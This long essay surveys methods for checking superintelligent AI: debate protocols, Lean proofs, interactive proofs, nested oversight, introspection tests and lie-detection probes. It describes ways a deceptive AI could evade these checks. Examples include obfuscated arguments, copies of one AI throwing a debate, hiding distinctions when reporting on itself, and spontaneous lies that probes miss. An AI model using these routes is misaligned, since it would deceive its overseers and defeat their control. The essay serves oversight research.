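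The researchers tried this on Gemma, a Google language model. Gemma wrote and scored several answers to each of many requests. The researchers then added one new word to its vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent that word, until asking for an answer with the quality it named made Gemma produce the kind of answer it had scored highly. When they later asked for answers with an extreme degree of the quality, Gemma scored those answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that extremely lacked it. People could start to work out what the word meant by reading the answers. A tiramisu recipe with the quality was effusive and used rich language, but when asked for one without it, Gemma refused.

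This is a small effect in one small model, and Gemma's concept of a good answer is one that people can readily understand. The researchers also note that a learner can refer to a concept without understanding it. They expect new words to help most with concepts just beyond what the learner already knows. According to Carey, children also learn number words before they know what the words mean, but they then spend years hearing other people use them correctly.

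A model might be able to explain a new word's meaning itself. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe in plain language what their new words meant. To test a description, they put it into a model's prompt and measured whether it produced the behavior the word was supposed to control. Some descriptions passed even though they contained what the researchers call "machine-only synonyms", words that look unrelated to a human reader but have a similar effect on the model. So a definition can pass this test and still teach a person nothing, or something false. Finding out whether people understand a definition would require testing them too.

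### Who marks the exam

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, describe how a model might teach people about itself. It would keep track of what a student knows, explain things in conversation, and make up quizzes to find the gaps. To measure her understanding, they suggest giving her new cases and asking her to predict how the model would classify them. If $c(x)$ is the model's classification of case $x$ and $\hat{c}(x)$ is her prediction, her score is the share of new cases for which

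$$\hat{c}(x) = c(x).$$

Testing a student on new cases is better than asking whether she found the explanation clear, because a student who merely found it persuasive would do badly on them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that language models can give persuasive explanations that misstate the real basis for their conclusions, and argues that people have understood something only if they can use it correctly.

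But $c$ comes from the teacher. Suppose the superintelligence calls the process in Plan B "drift", shows the residents 100 treatments labeled by whether they cause it, and then quizzes them on 100 more. They match its labels 95 times. They have learned how the AI uses the word with them, but they could still have scored 95 if it had left the most objectionable kinds of drift out of both the lessons and the quiz. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach relies on a cooperative model and may be the wrong tool for a deceptive one. They add that even a cooperative model might teach the wrong thing, because models know little about why they behave as they do.

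The grandmasters' exam had the same weakness, because it treated AlphaZero's moves as the correct answers. This matters little in chess, because anyone who doubts a move can play the position out, and a beginner can recognise checkmate without understanding the plan that led to it. Chess players also have ratings based on their results, so researchers could check whether the lessons made a player stronger. The gap between AlphaZero's concepts and human ones is also unusually small. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that many of AlphaZero's internal representations correspond closely to human chess concepts, although it was trained without any human games.

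The residents have no equivalent of checkmate for "in your interest", but they could test part of what they had learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* suggests that the strongest test of an AI's teaching is whether scientists can then solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that were beyond them before. If somebody had taught the doctor in 1750 about bacteria, she could have predicted that boiling the water would make the deadly well safe, and tested this without having to trust her teacher. With a concept of drift, the residents might likewise know where to look for it and what kind of instrument to build, and they might then be able to tell the plans apart.

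That would confirm the AI's description of the process. The residents would still have to decide whether they minded the process, and the lessons could affect that decision. Suppose the AI teaches one class about drift by comparing it to coffee, schooling and a good night's sleep, and another by comparing it to propaganda, hypnosis and addiction. Both classes learn to recognise drift equally well and make the same correct predictions about it, but the first might accept Plan B and the second refuse it. Even an honest teacher can't avoid this problem, because it has to start with some example, and every comparison emphasises some features of drift over others.

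The residents could use several courses with very different examples and compare the classes' verdicts. If all the classes accepted Plan B, the choice of examples would be a less likely explanation for their agreement. If they disagreed, the verdict would depend on how the residents had been taught, and they would still have to work out which course had taught them to judge well.

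## Checking an argument one step at a time

The residents may be able to check the AI's reasons without understanding them. Someone who can't follow a long argument can often check a single step of it, and if every step holds, so does the conclusion. Computer scientists have found several ways for a weak party to check a stronger one by this approach, and one of these methods recently worked on a proof that hardly anybody can follow.

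### A long proof and a small checker

Mathematicians don't yet know why the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they accept its 17-million-line proof because it is written in Lean. Each step of a Lean proof applies a fixed logical rule to earlier results, and a fairly small program called the kernel rejects the whole proof if any step breaks a rule. Unless the kernel has a bug, even a superintelligence that wanted to deceive people couldn't get it to accept a false theorem. A Lean proof is therefore the kind of certificate the residents need.

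Reading a sample of the proof would be no substitute for checking every line. If one of the proof's 17 million lines were faulty, someone who read 1,000 lines at random would have about a 0.006 per cent chance of finding it.

People still have to confirm that the theorem Lean has checked is the one they meant. This is a much smaller job than checking the proof, since the statement takes only a few lines and some standard definitions, but it can go wrong. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, excluding −2, −4, −6 and so on, where the function is also zero. A statement that omitted this exclusion would be a different and false claim. Lean also defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a reader who doesn't know this could misread a formula that involves division.

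### Twenty tosses of a coin

The kernel checks every line of a proof, but a checker can sometimes read far less if she can ask questions whose answers the other party can't prepare. Computer scientists call this exchange an interactive proof. The checker is the verifier, and the other, stronger party is the prover.

Suppose Vera is colour-blind and owns two balls that look the same to her. Paul tells her that one is red and the other green. She can test him as follows:

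1. She shows Paul the balls, one in each hand.
2. She puts them behind her back and tosses a coin where he can't see it. If it lands heads, she swaps the balls. If it lands tails, she doesn't.
3. She shows him the balls again and asks whether she swapped them.

If the colours differ, Paul can answer correctly every time. If the balls are identical, he can only guess, and his chance of getting $k$ answers right in a row is

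$$2^{-k}.$$

After 20 tosses, the chance that a false claim passes is less than one in a million. The test therefore has soundness, meaning that a false claim has only a small probability of passing.

Vera ends up almost certain of a difference she can't see. This is consistent with Mahran's results about judges who draw fewer distinctions. Paul's answers show only that he can tell a swap from no swap, and Vera can tell them apart too because she tossed the coin. She infers that the colours differ, since otherwise Paul would have no way of knowing whether she had made a swap.

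The residents could run the same test with two identical jugs, each holding water treated under a different plan. If the AI always knew which jug was which, they would learn that the plans differ. But an AI that wanted to hide the difference would guess, and even if the test succeeded, the residents wouldn't know whether they should mind the difference.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with modest computing power can use random questions to check a huge range of answers she could never work out herself. His method turns the original problem into equations, so it only works for problems that can be stated formally. A different procedure is more promising when the answer ultimately depends on human opinion.

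### Two AIs and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that people judge a contest between two AIs instead of judging one AI directly:

1. Both AIs see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the AI that said the most useful true thing.
4. One AI wins and the other loses, and developers train both to win.

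In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind.

Alice and Bob mention only some of what matters about Alaska and Bali. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of arguments, replies and replies to replies, and the judge sees only one path through it. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, because the loser would have taken a better path if there had been one. This inference depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

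They also worked out how much such a judge could settle in an ideal case. They replaced the human with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alice wants $H$ to output 1, and Bob wants it to output 0. If both play perfectly on a question $q$, Alice wins exactly when

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

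Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, for every reply $x_1$ by Bob, she has a further statement $x_2$, and so on, until $H$ decides in her favor.

With no statements, $H$ can settle only questions it could answer alone. With one statement from Alice, it can settle questions whose answers are easy to check once someone has found them, as with a completed sudoku. If the number of statements can grow as a power of the question's length, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the set of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew how to write every PSPACE question in this alternating form.

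Counting prime numbers shows how little the judge has to check. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499. She must then say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob identifies a wrong count, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the total Alice gave and whether that last number is prime.

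*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) reduced the judge's share of the work further. It shows that any question an efficient debate can settle can be settled by a debate in which the number of symbols the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed amount of reading.

Debate would also help the residents with questions they don't know to ask. A lone AI could reassure them about Plan B by truthfully saying that every test their doctors know how to run will find them healthy. An opposing AI could win the debate by pointing out what those tests miss.

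### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob could expose Alice's false count because he could count the primes himself. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported, in *Debate update*, on debates in which people played both the debaters and the judges. They found problems and changed the rules to deal with them. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous word and choose its meaning only after the opponent had replied. Debaters can counter this by cross-examining each other about what they meant. But Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a case with a fatal error that is very hard to find.

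Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with another question about primes. Suppose $x$ is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice claims that $x$ is itself prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of $x$ into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of $x$. Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that $x$ isn't prime but doesn't find its factors, so he knows one of Alice's ten claims is false. To say which, he would have to find the smaller factor, and no published method can do that in a reasonable time if the primes are large enough. If he guesses, he will probably pick a true claim, and Alice will win.

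Alice can't find the factor either. She doesn't need to know where her argument fails, only that Bob won't find out.

The judge can't take Bob's word that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about any long argument, including a correct one. In this example, Bob could show the judge the Miller–Rabin test instead, but other questions may have no such shortcut.

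One solution, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), lets the honest debater win with a limited amount of computing. But as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that people could judge. For example, a programmer would have to document how and why every piece of her code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This gives up the main attraction of debate, which was that nobody had to write or read most of the argument.

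### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the short debates but give Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the false claim, only to say how likely each claim is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his probability that the correct answer is "yes".
2. Alice breaks her case into a few smaller claims. Bob gives probabilities for these, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
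3. Alice picks one of the claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for that claim, until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

Alice gains points if Bob's probability is wrong in the direction she named and loses points if it is wrong in the other direction. The number of points depends on the size of the error. In the last round, the error is how far Bob's probability is from the human verdict. In earlier rounds, it is how far his probability is from the one implied by his probabilities for the smaller claims.

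With the ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one of the claims is false and that each has a 0.9 chance of being true. This implies that Alice's argument fails. If she picks a range at random and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the remaining time. On average she gets

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Alice could do better if she knew where the flaw was. But the theorem lets Bob use her abilities to work out his probabilities, so he could take that knowledge into account.

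Bob's new power creates a problem for an honest Alice. He can attack a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that she can win only if two conditions hold. She must know the correct answer to every claim that could come up, and her argument must be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each claim has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong,

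$$\Pr(\text{the conclusion is wrong}) \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a sceptic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. If each favourable study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4 per cent chance of being wrong. In a chain of 50 steps that all have to hold, $\rho$ is 50, and a 1 per cent chance of error in each step could give the conclusion a 50 per cent chance of being wrong. Conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence therefore tend to be more stable than those that rest on long chains of reasoning.

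The protection against a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on either condition. For any strategy she uses, there is a Bob who limits her average reward as follows:

$$\text{Alice's average reward} \;\le\; \frac{\Pr(\text{her answer is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta.$$

Here $d$ is the number of levels at which the debaters break claims down, and $\eta$ is a margin of error that Bob can shrink by computing more. So if the honest side's conditions fail, people may reject a correct answer, but Alice doesn't earn more by giving a wrong one.

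This protection can require a lot of computing from Bob. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$, the first term is at most $1/4^6$, or 1 in 4,096. The margin $\eta$ has to be smaller than that for the bound to be informative. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' upper limit on Bob's computing contains the factor $1/\eta^2$, which would then be more than 16 million. It also contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims at each level. With ten claims, this factor is over a billion. Because this is an upper limit, Bob might need far less computing in practice.

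Even this theorem was hard to check by reading. The first version's definition of stability caused an error in the main result. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are listed as authors on the July 2026 revision.

### What the last step needs

To use Lean to check "this plan is in your interest", someone would have to turn the sentence into a formal statement. The AI could propose one, along with a proof that its plan satisfies it. Lean's kernel might accept the proof in a day, but the residents would still have to decide whether the statement captured their interest. Mathematicians already agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis meant, so they had to confirm only that a few lines of Lean expressed it. The residents haven't agreed on what "interest" means, and the present-desire, list and ideal-adviser readings can lead to different conclusions about Plan B.

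Even a narrower statement would leave something for people to check outside the proof. "Lead in the tap water will stay below a given level for ten years" is clear enough, but a proof of it would have to start from a model of the town's pipes, and a proof in Lean can't establish that the model matches the real pipes. The residents could partly check the match by digging up pipes.

The judge in a debate can work in ordinary language, so debate doesn't need a formal statement, but it does need to end in a claim the judge can decide. Suppose Bob objects that Plan B will alter the residents' later judgement. Alice replies that schooling does too. Bob answers that the residents would object to this alteration if they understood it, and Alice disagrees. The debaters can break this into smaller claims about what the process does, and instruments might settle some of those. But eventually they reach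 a claim such as "someone who understood this would mind it", and the residents are no better at judging that claim than they were at the start.

They could judge it anyway, using the best description the debaters can give them, but the PSPACE theorem doesn't show that they would be right. It takes the judge's verdicts on the last steps as given and shows that perfect play finds the answer those verdicts lead to. If the residents consistently misjudge one kind of last step, their mistake will carry through to the conclusion even if the debaters play perfectly. The theorem about Bob's probabilities also defines a correct answer by human judgement.

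Bob may be able to choose a line of argument that ends in a factual claim whose importance the residents can see without understanding the process. For example, he could argue that Plan B is the only one of 100 treatments after which the residents would hand the council's powers to the AI. Although that claim is hard to test, arguments like it should let debate expose some cases of manipulation that questioning a single AI would miss.

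Debate also works only if Bob tries to win, because every result about it assumes that each side pursues its own reward. If Alice and Bob are copies of one superintelligence that prioritizes carrying out Plan B over reward, Bob can lose on purpose, and the case for the plan will look stronger to the residents.

### Judges under test

In the first experiment on debate, Irving and colleagues used as the judge an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from only a few pixels. Two AIs argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to show it. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent, and with four pixels, from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. A weak judge can therefore become much more accurate when two AIs choose what it sees, even if one of them is trying to mislead it.

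But the AIs couldn't lie about the pixels. Irving and colleagues make this a condition of the method, since two debaters can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin. A judge likewise couldn't see much of what a superintelligence would cite about Plan B.

Debate has had mixed results with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that earlier studies found some signs that debate helps model judges on standard question sets. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues found in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (November 2026) that debate gave a model judge little or no advantage over working alone.

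Neither outcome is strong evidence about obfuscated arguments. Irving has written that the experiments since Barnes and Christiano's have been underpowered in various ways to detect the problem. He wants more studies with human participants, and sets of questions designed to provoke the problem.

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between an overseer and a stronger system grows. They treated oversight as a contest between the two and used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. They tested this on a version of the simple game Nim, then had AI models of different abilities play four oversight games: debate, the party game Mafia, a wargame, and one about backdoors hidden in computer code. In their model, a system's rating in a game rises with its general ability, except when it is too weak to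 play properly or so strong that more ability no longer helps.

They used these results to study nested oversight. People would trust one AI to oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee a stronger one still. By the standard Elo formula, an overseer who is $G$ points behind but gains an advantage of $a$ points from her role succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(G-a)/400}}.$$

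Suppose the strongest system is 800 points ahead of the people, and overseeing gives a 400-point advantage at each step (both numbers are invented).

| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are easier to oversee, but each one is another opportunity to fail, so beyond a certain number, adding steps lowers the chance of success. Engels and colleagues derive the best number of steps for different conditions. The overseer's advantage $a$ matters most. If overseeing were no easier than escaping oversight, a single step would be best here, and it would succeed only about once in 100 attempts. The advantage is huge for a claim that Lean can check. Nobody knows how large it would be for a claim about someone's interests,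 or whether it would exist at all.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

Scalable oversight refers to methods, including debate, that let weaker supervisors oversee stronger AIs. In August 2026, Irving discussed scalable oversight during part of a 90-minute public debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records that they began by taking turns to state beliefs, using the height of their hands to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected that aligning a superintelligence was more or less beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

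Yudkowsky gives his reasons in *The Problem* (2025), an essay he wrote with Rob Bensinger and others. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would very probably pursue the wrong goals, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. They also stress that AI can pass through the human range quickly. In Go, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best in about a year. If general ability rose as quickly, people would have little time to try out oversight on AIs only slightly more capable than themselves, as nested oversight requires.

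Irving's published work gives reasons for more hope. When two AIs compete, the critic gets stronger along with the AI it criticises, so a human judge doesn't have to keep up with either. An honest Bob can also resist an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw, using about as much computing power as his opponent. If people can train AIs to play the game well, human limitations matter much less than they would if people had to inspect the AI's plans themselves.

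Someone could accept all of Irving's theorems and still agree with Yudkowsky. The theorems describe what happens when both debaters play well and care about winning, and when people judge the last steps correctly. They don't show that a company's actual training will produce such debaters. Experiments on weaker AIs could provide evidence about that, but only if a superintelligence would behave the same way. Irving thinks this evidence is worth building up. Yudkowsky thinks the institutions doing so are unlikely to succeed, and that a failed attempt with a real superintelligence might leave no chance to try again.

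Paul Christiano, who helped invent debate, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, according to Patel's (2026) introduction to an interview with him. The hope is that AIs will work out a solution as they become more capable.

### Judging the AIs' own proposals

People would then have to judge the AIs' solution themselves or trust other AIs to judge it. Judging safety research is a useful test case for the residents' problem because neither Lean nor a simple measurement can determine whether the research is good.

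Models on their own tend to approve too much. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether 12 models could tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. On 327 proposals that experts had also judged, the models approved 91.2 per cent of the sound ones but also 64.8 per cent of the unsound ones. More aggressive prompts mostly made the models harsher rather than better at telling the difference. With these prompts, the models caught 85.0 per cent of the unsound proposals, but a score that counts both kinds of mistake rose only from 48.7 to 56.6 out of 100, so they must also have rejected many more of the sound ones.

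In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four experienced researchers scored each set of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs where the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

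The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs. Baig and colleagues compared the labels with scores from the other pair of researchers and estimated that another human researcher would have agreed on 77 per cent. Agreement was 83 per cent on the 50 comparisons where one other person had scored both proposals.

With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 percentage points. Tossing a coin for every pair would match Fable 5's score about 4 times in 100. Baig and colleagues tested many models, so luck could account for some of the best one's lead. Almost all the others scored within the range expected from guessing.

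Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. These results give no sign that skill at those tests carries over to this kind of judgement.

The 77 per cent measures how often experts agreed with one another after Baig and colleagues had removed the closest and least certain cases. It doesn't measure how often they were right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. Before the discussions and the filtering, agreement was 53 per cent. Some disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal, and discussion could clear those up. Others were about whether a technique would work, which the researchers could settle only by trying it. If an AI disagrees with the experts about such a proposal, its score on *TASTE* will fall even if it has seen something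 they missed.

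## Examining the AI instead of its answer

Proofs and debates test what an AI says, but a claim about its motives is about the AI itself, so the residents might check that claim by examining the AI. They have one advantage over a patient who wonders about her doctor's motives, because developers can record every number a model computes while it answers. Developers can also copy the model, alter the copy and ask it the same question again.

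Asking an AI about its motives would still be the simplest way to learn them, but even an honest AI may be wrong about its own motives.

### Whether an AI can observe itself

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to some of their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, since you know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour. Motives are a harder case. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often lack direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and explain themselves using general beliefs about how people decide. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concludes that someone may accurately report information involved in her thinking and still explain her decision wrongly.

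A language model can also be right about itself without observing itself. A model's "temperature" setting controls how randomly it chooses words. A model may correctly report that its temperature is high, but a second model that reads the same text can work this out equally well.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, devised a test that a model can't pass by rereading its own words. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. The test changes them as follows:

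1. Record the activations for some text in capital letters and subtract those for a control text. The difference represents the idea of "all caps".
2. Tell the model that someone may have injected a "thought" into it.
3. Add the difference to the model's activations, or in control trials add nothing.
4. Ask the model whether it notices an injected thought, and what the thought is about.

When Lindsey injected a concept into the right layer at the right strength, the best models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named it about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey writes that failures "remain the norm". Even in successful trials, the models may have made up the rest of their descriptions, such as a remark that the thought seemed "overly intense".

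The success rate depends heavily on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on a model called Qwen-32B. The model reported only 0.3 per cent of injections at first, but 39.9 per cent after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Before reading the document, it usually denied any injection, even though its inner layers carried clear signals of one.

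In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that it is too early to call any of this introspection. They added trials in which they used the prompt's wording to push a model towards a concept, without editing its activations. Four models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues point out that a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number crossed a threshold, and be reliable without monitoring the model's state as such.

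The residents could accept a rule like that, just as they rely on smoke alarms. They need a report that would have been different if the AI's motives had been different. Lindsey calls a similar requirement "grounding", and it is close to what an answer must meet to count as checked. A report that changes in only a fifth of the cases where it should would be weak evidence.

### Asking a model what it would do

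Motives affect conduct, so another test of self-knowledge is whether a model can predict its own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, then asked the models to predict the results. In one evaluation, they recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer in each exam subject when a user pushed back. They scored the predictions by their correlation with actual behaviour, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

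| Source of the prediction | Information supplied | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | The exact test questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | None | 0.53 |

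Asking a model about itself was therefore no better than asking it about AI in general. The models' answers about themselves were also too favourable. They gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower when the question was about "you" than when it was about AI in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted it would never give in to pushback in any subject, but it sometimes did. The newest and largest models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

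Other evidence is more favourable. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The survey calls the overall evidence for privileged access "mixed".

In the experiment most relevant to motives, as Singh and colleagues describe it, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features of a decision, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have worked them out from general knowledge about AI. But they may have been recalling a fact about themselves stored during training, rather than observing how they were deciding. A stored description would be good enough for the residents until the AI's priorities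 changed. Blandfort and Pawar met a similar problem when they trained a model on records of its own behaviour. The training changed that behaviour, so the model's description of itself was partly out of date.

A superintelligence could presumably learn far more about itself, for instance by experimenting on copies. But the residents couldn't follow that research, and they would have to check its findings too.

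### What an honest self-report leaves out

An AI's self-knowledge also has a limit that greater capability would shift but not eliminate. The AI bases any report about itself on what it perceives, so Mahran's result about judges applies to it too. If two situations look the same to the AI, even a completely honest report can't indicate that they differ. The AI can list questions it has answered wrongly, but not distinctions it has never drawn, because it could learn of those only from someone who draws them.

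The same reasoning applies to motives if we count facts about the AI's own workings as part of the situation. Suppose training has made the water AI pursue either what the residents would endorse as they are today or what they would endorse after whatever the treatment does to them. Both aims would have led to the same action in every case so far. If the AI can't tell which aim it has from anything it can observe about itself, it will honestly say "I am aiming at your good" in either case. A superintelligence that could study its own network might notice this difference but miss others.

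Mahran also considers an AI that chooses its self-report strategically. If it claims to see a difference that it doesn't see, a judge who does see it can expose the claim by testing both cases. But an AI that hides a difference it does see can answer every question as though it didn't. So if the AI says it can't tell Plan A from Plan B, behavioural tests alone can't prove it wrong, though examining its activations might.

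### Training a probe

The standard tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers the researchers fit to examples. Each piece of text gets a single score, and the researchers count the text as a lie if its score is above a threshold they choose.

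*Did you lie?* (2026) describes a common way to train a probe to detect lies. Researchers instruct a model either to be honest or to deceive, then give it a factual statement with the last five words removed. They record the model's activations near the end of the shortened statement and choose weights that give high scores after instructions to deceive and low scores after instructions to be honest. The study also tests a second kind of probe, which reads the activations while the model answers a yes-or-no question about whether it lied, so researchers don't have to rely on the answer itself.

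With a reliable probe of this kind, the residents could find out whether the AI believed its own "yes". That would help with both claims, though the belief could still be false.

### Success on known lies

To measure a probe's accuracy, researchers need cases where they already know whether the model is lying. They usually report AUC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

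In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes trained on one kind of falsehood detected politically motivated falsehoods with an AUC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest. The probes could also identify the hidden goals of most models trained to have one. The exception was a model trained to underperform at mathematics, where the AUC was only 0.63.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 per cent of the cases containing falsification when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when the threshold was tightened to allow 1 per cent.

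Suppose a probe with these error rates screened 10,000 answers, 100 of which were lies. At the first threshold, it would flag about 57 lies and 198 honest answers, so about 22 per cent of the flagged answers would be lies. At the stricter threshold, it would flag about 19 lies and 99 honest answers, so only 16 per cent would be lies.

The *AgentDecept* probe didn't read the activations of the model that had produced the falsehoods, either. The researchers replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations, so the probe must have relied on signs of falsification in the transcripts. A superintelligence lying about Plan B might leave no signs that a weaker model could detect.

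Most of the lies in these tests are also ones the model was instructed to tell. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared instructed lies with spontaneous ones, which a model told unprompted. The AUC for detecting lies was between 0.90 and 1.00 for instructed lies but only between 0.53 and 0.72 for spontaneous ones. Only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive answers and 122 of the larger model's 2,928 were spontaneous. If a superintelligence lied to the residents, the lie would probably be spontaneous.

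Lie detectors also miss deception that involves no lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that some developers call their probes deception probes but train them only on examples of lying. Such a probe might not flag the AI if it misled the residents with a true sentence about their doctors' tests.

### What a probe may be tracking

Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They tested two early probes, which failed to generalise in simple ways, and argued that such methods would probably fail even if language models do have beliefs. A probe learns whatever separates the true statements in its training examples from the false ones. If all the true statements are also widely accepted, the probe may detect wide acceptance instead of what the model believes.

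Later work has found that probes make mistakes of this kind. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that linear probes often fail when statements change from affirmative to negative, and may respond to the word "not" instead of to lying. In a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), researchers inserted replies that made no claim about the fact in question, so none could be a lie. Probes could still identify which instructions the model had received. A probe that separates honest from deceptive runs may therefore be detecting the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself.

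Researchers can test a probe on cases where the rival explanations predict different readings. If they suspect it detects popular opinion, they can try it on true statements that most people reject. They can also alter a model's activations in the direction the probe reads and see whether the model answers and acts as though its belief had changed. The choice of layer also matters. In one experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes still read the true answer from a model's middle layers, and their readings reversed only in later layers.

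Levinstein and Herrmann reject several arguments that language models can't have beliefs, and think the question is largely one for experiment. But each experiment can rule out only the explanations that somebody has thought of. The residents could train a probe on treatments they understand, labelling each by whether it was in their interest. The probe might learn to read the AI's belief about what is in their interest, or its belief about what they would approve of. Either would fit every label, just as a direct translator and a human simulator both fit the labels in the vault.

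### Asking a second model about the activations

A probe answers only the question that researchers trained it on. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations in ordinary words. In one test, they used models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "tree", without ever saying it:

1. They gave the secretive model a prompt and recorded its activations.
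2. They wrote a prompt for the oracle that contained a question and some placeholder symbols.
3. They added the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders.
4. The oracle answered the question in words.

If $v$ is a list of recorded activations and $h$ is the oracle's list at a placeholder, the new list is

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The fraction scales $v$ so that the addition is as large as what was already there.

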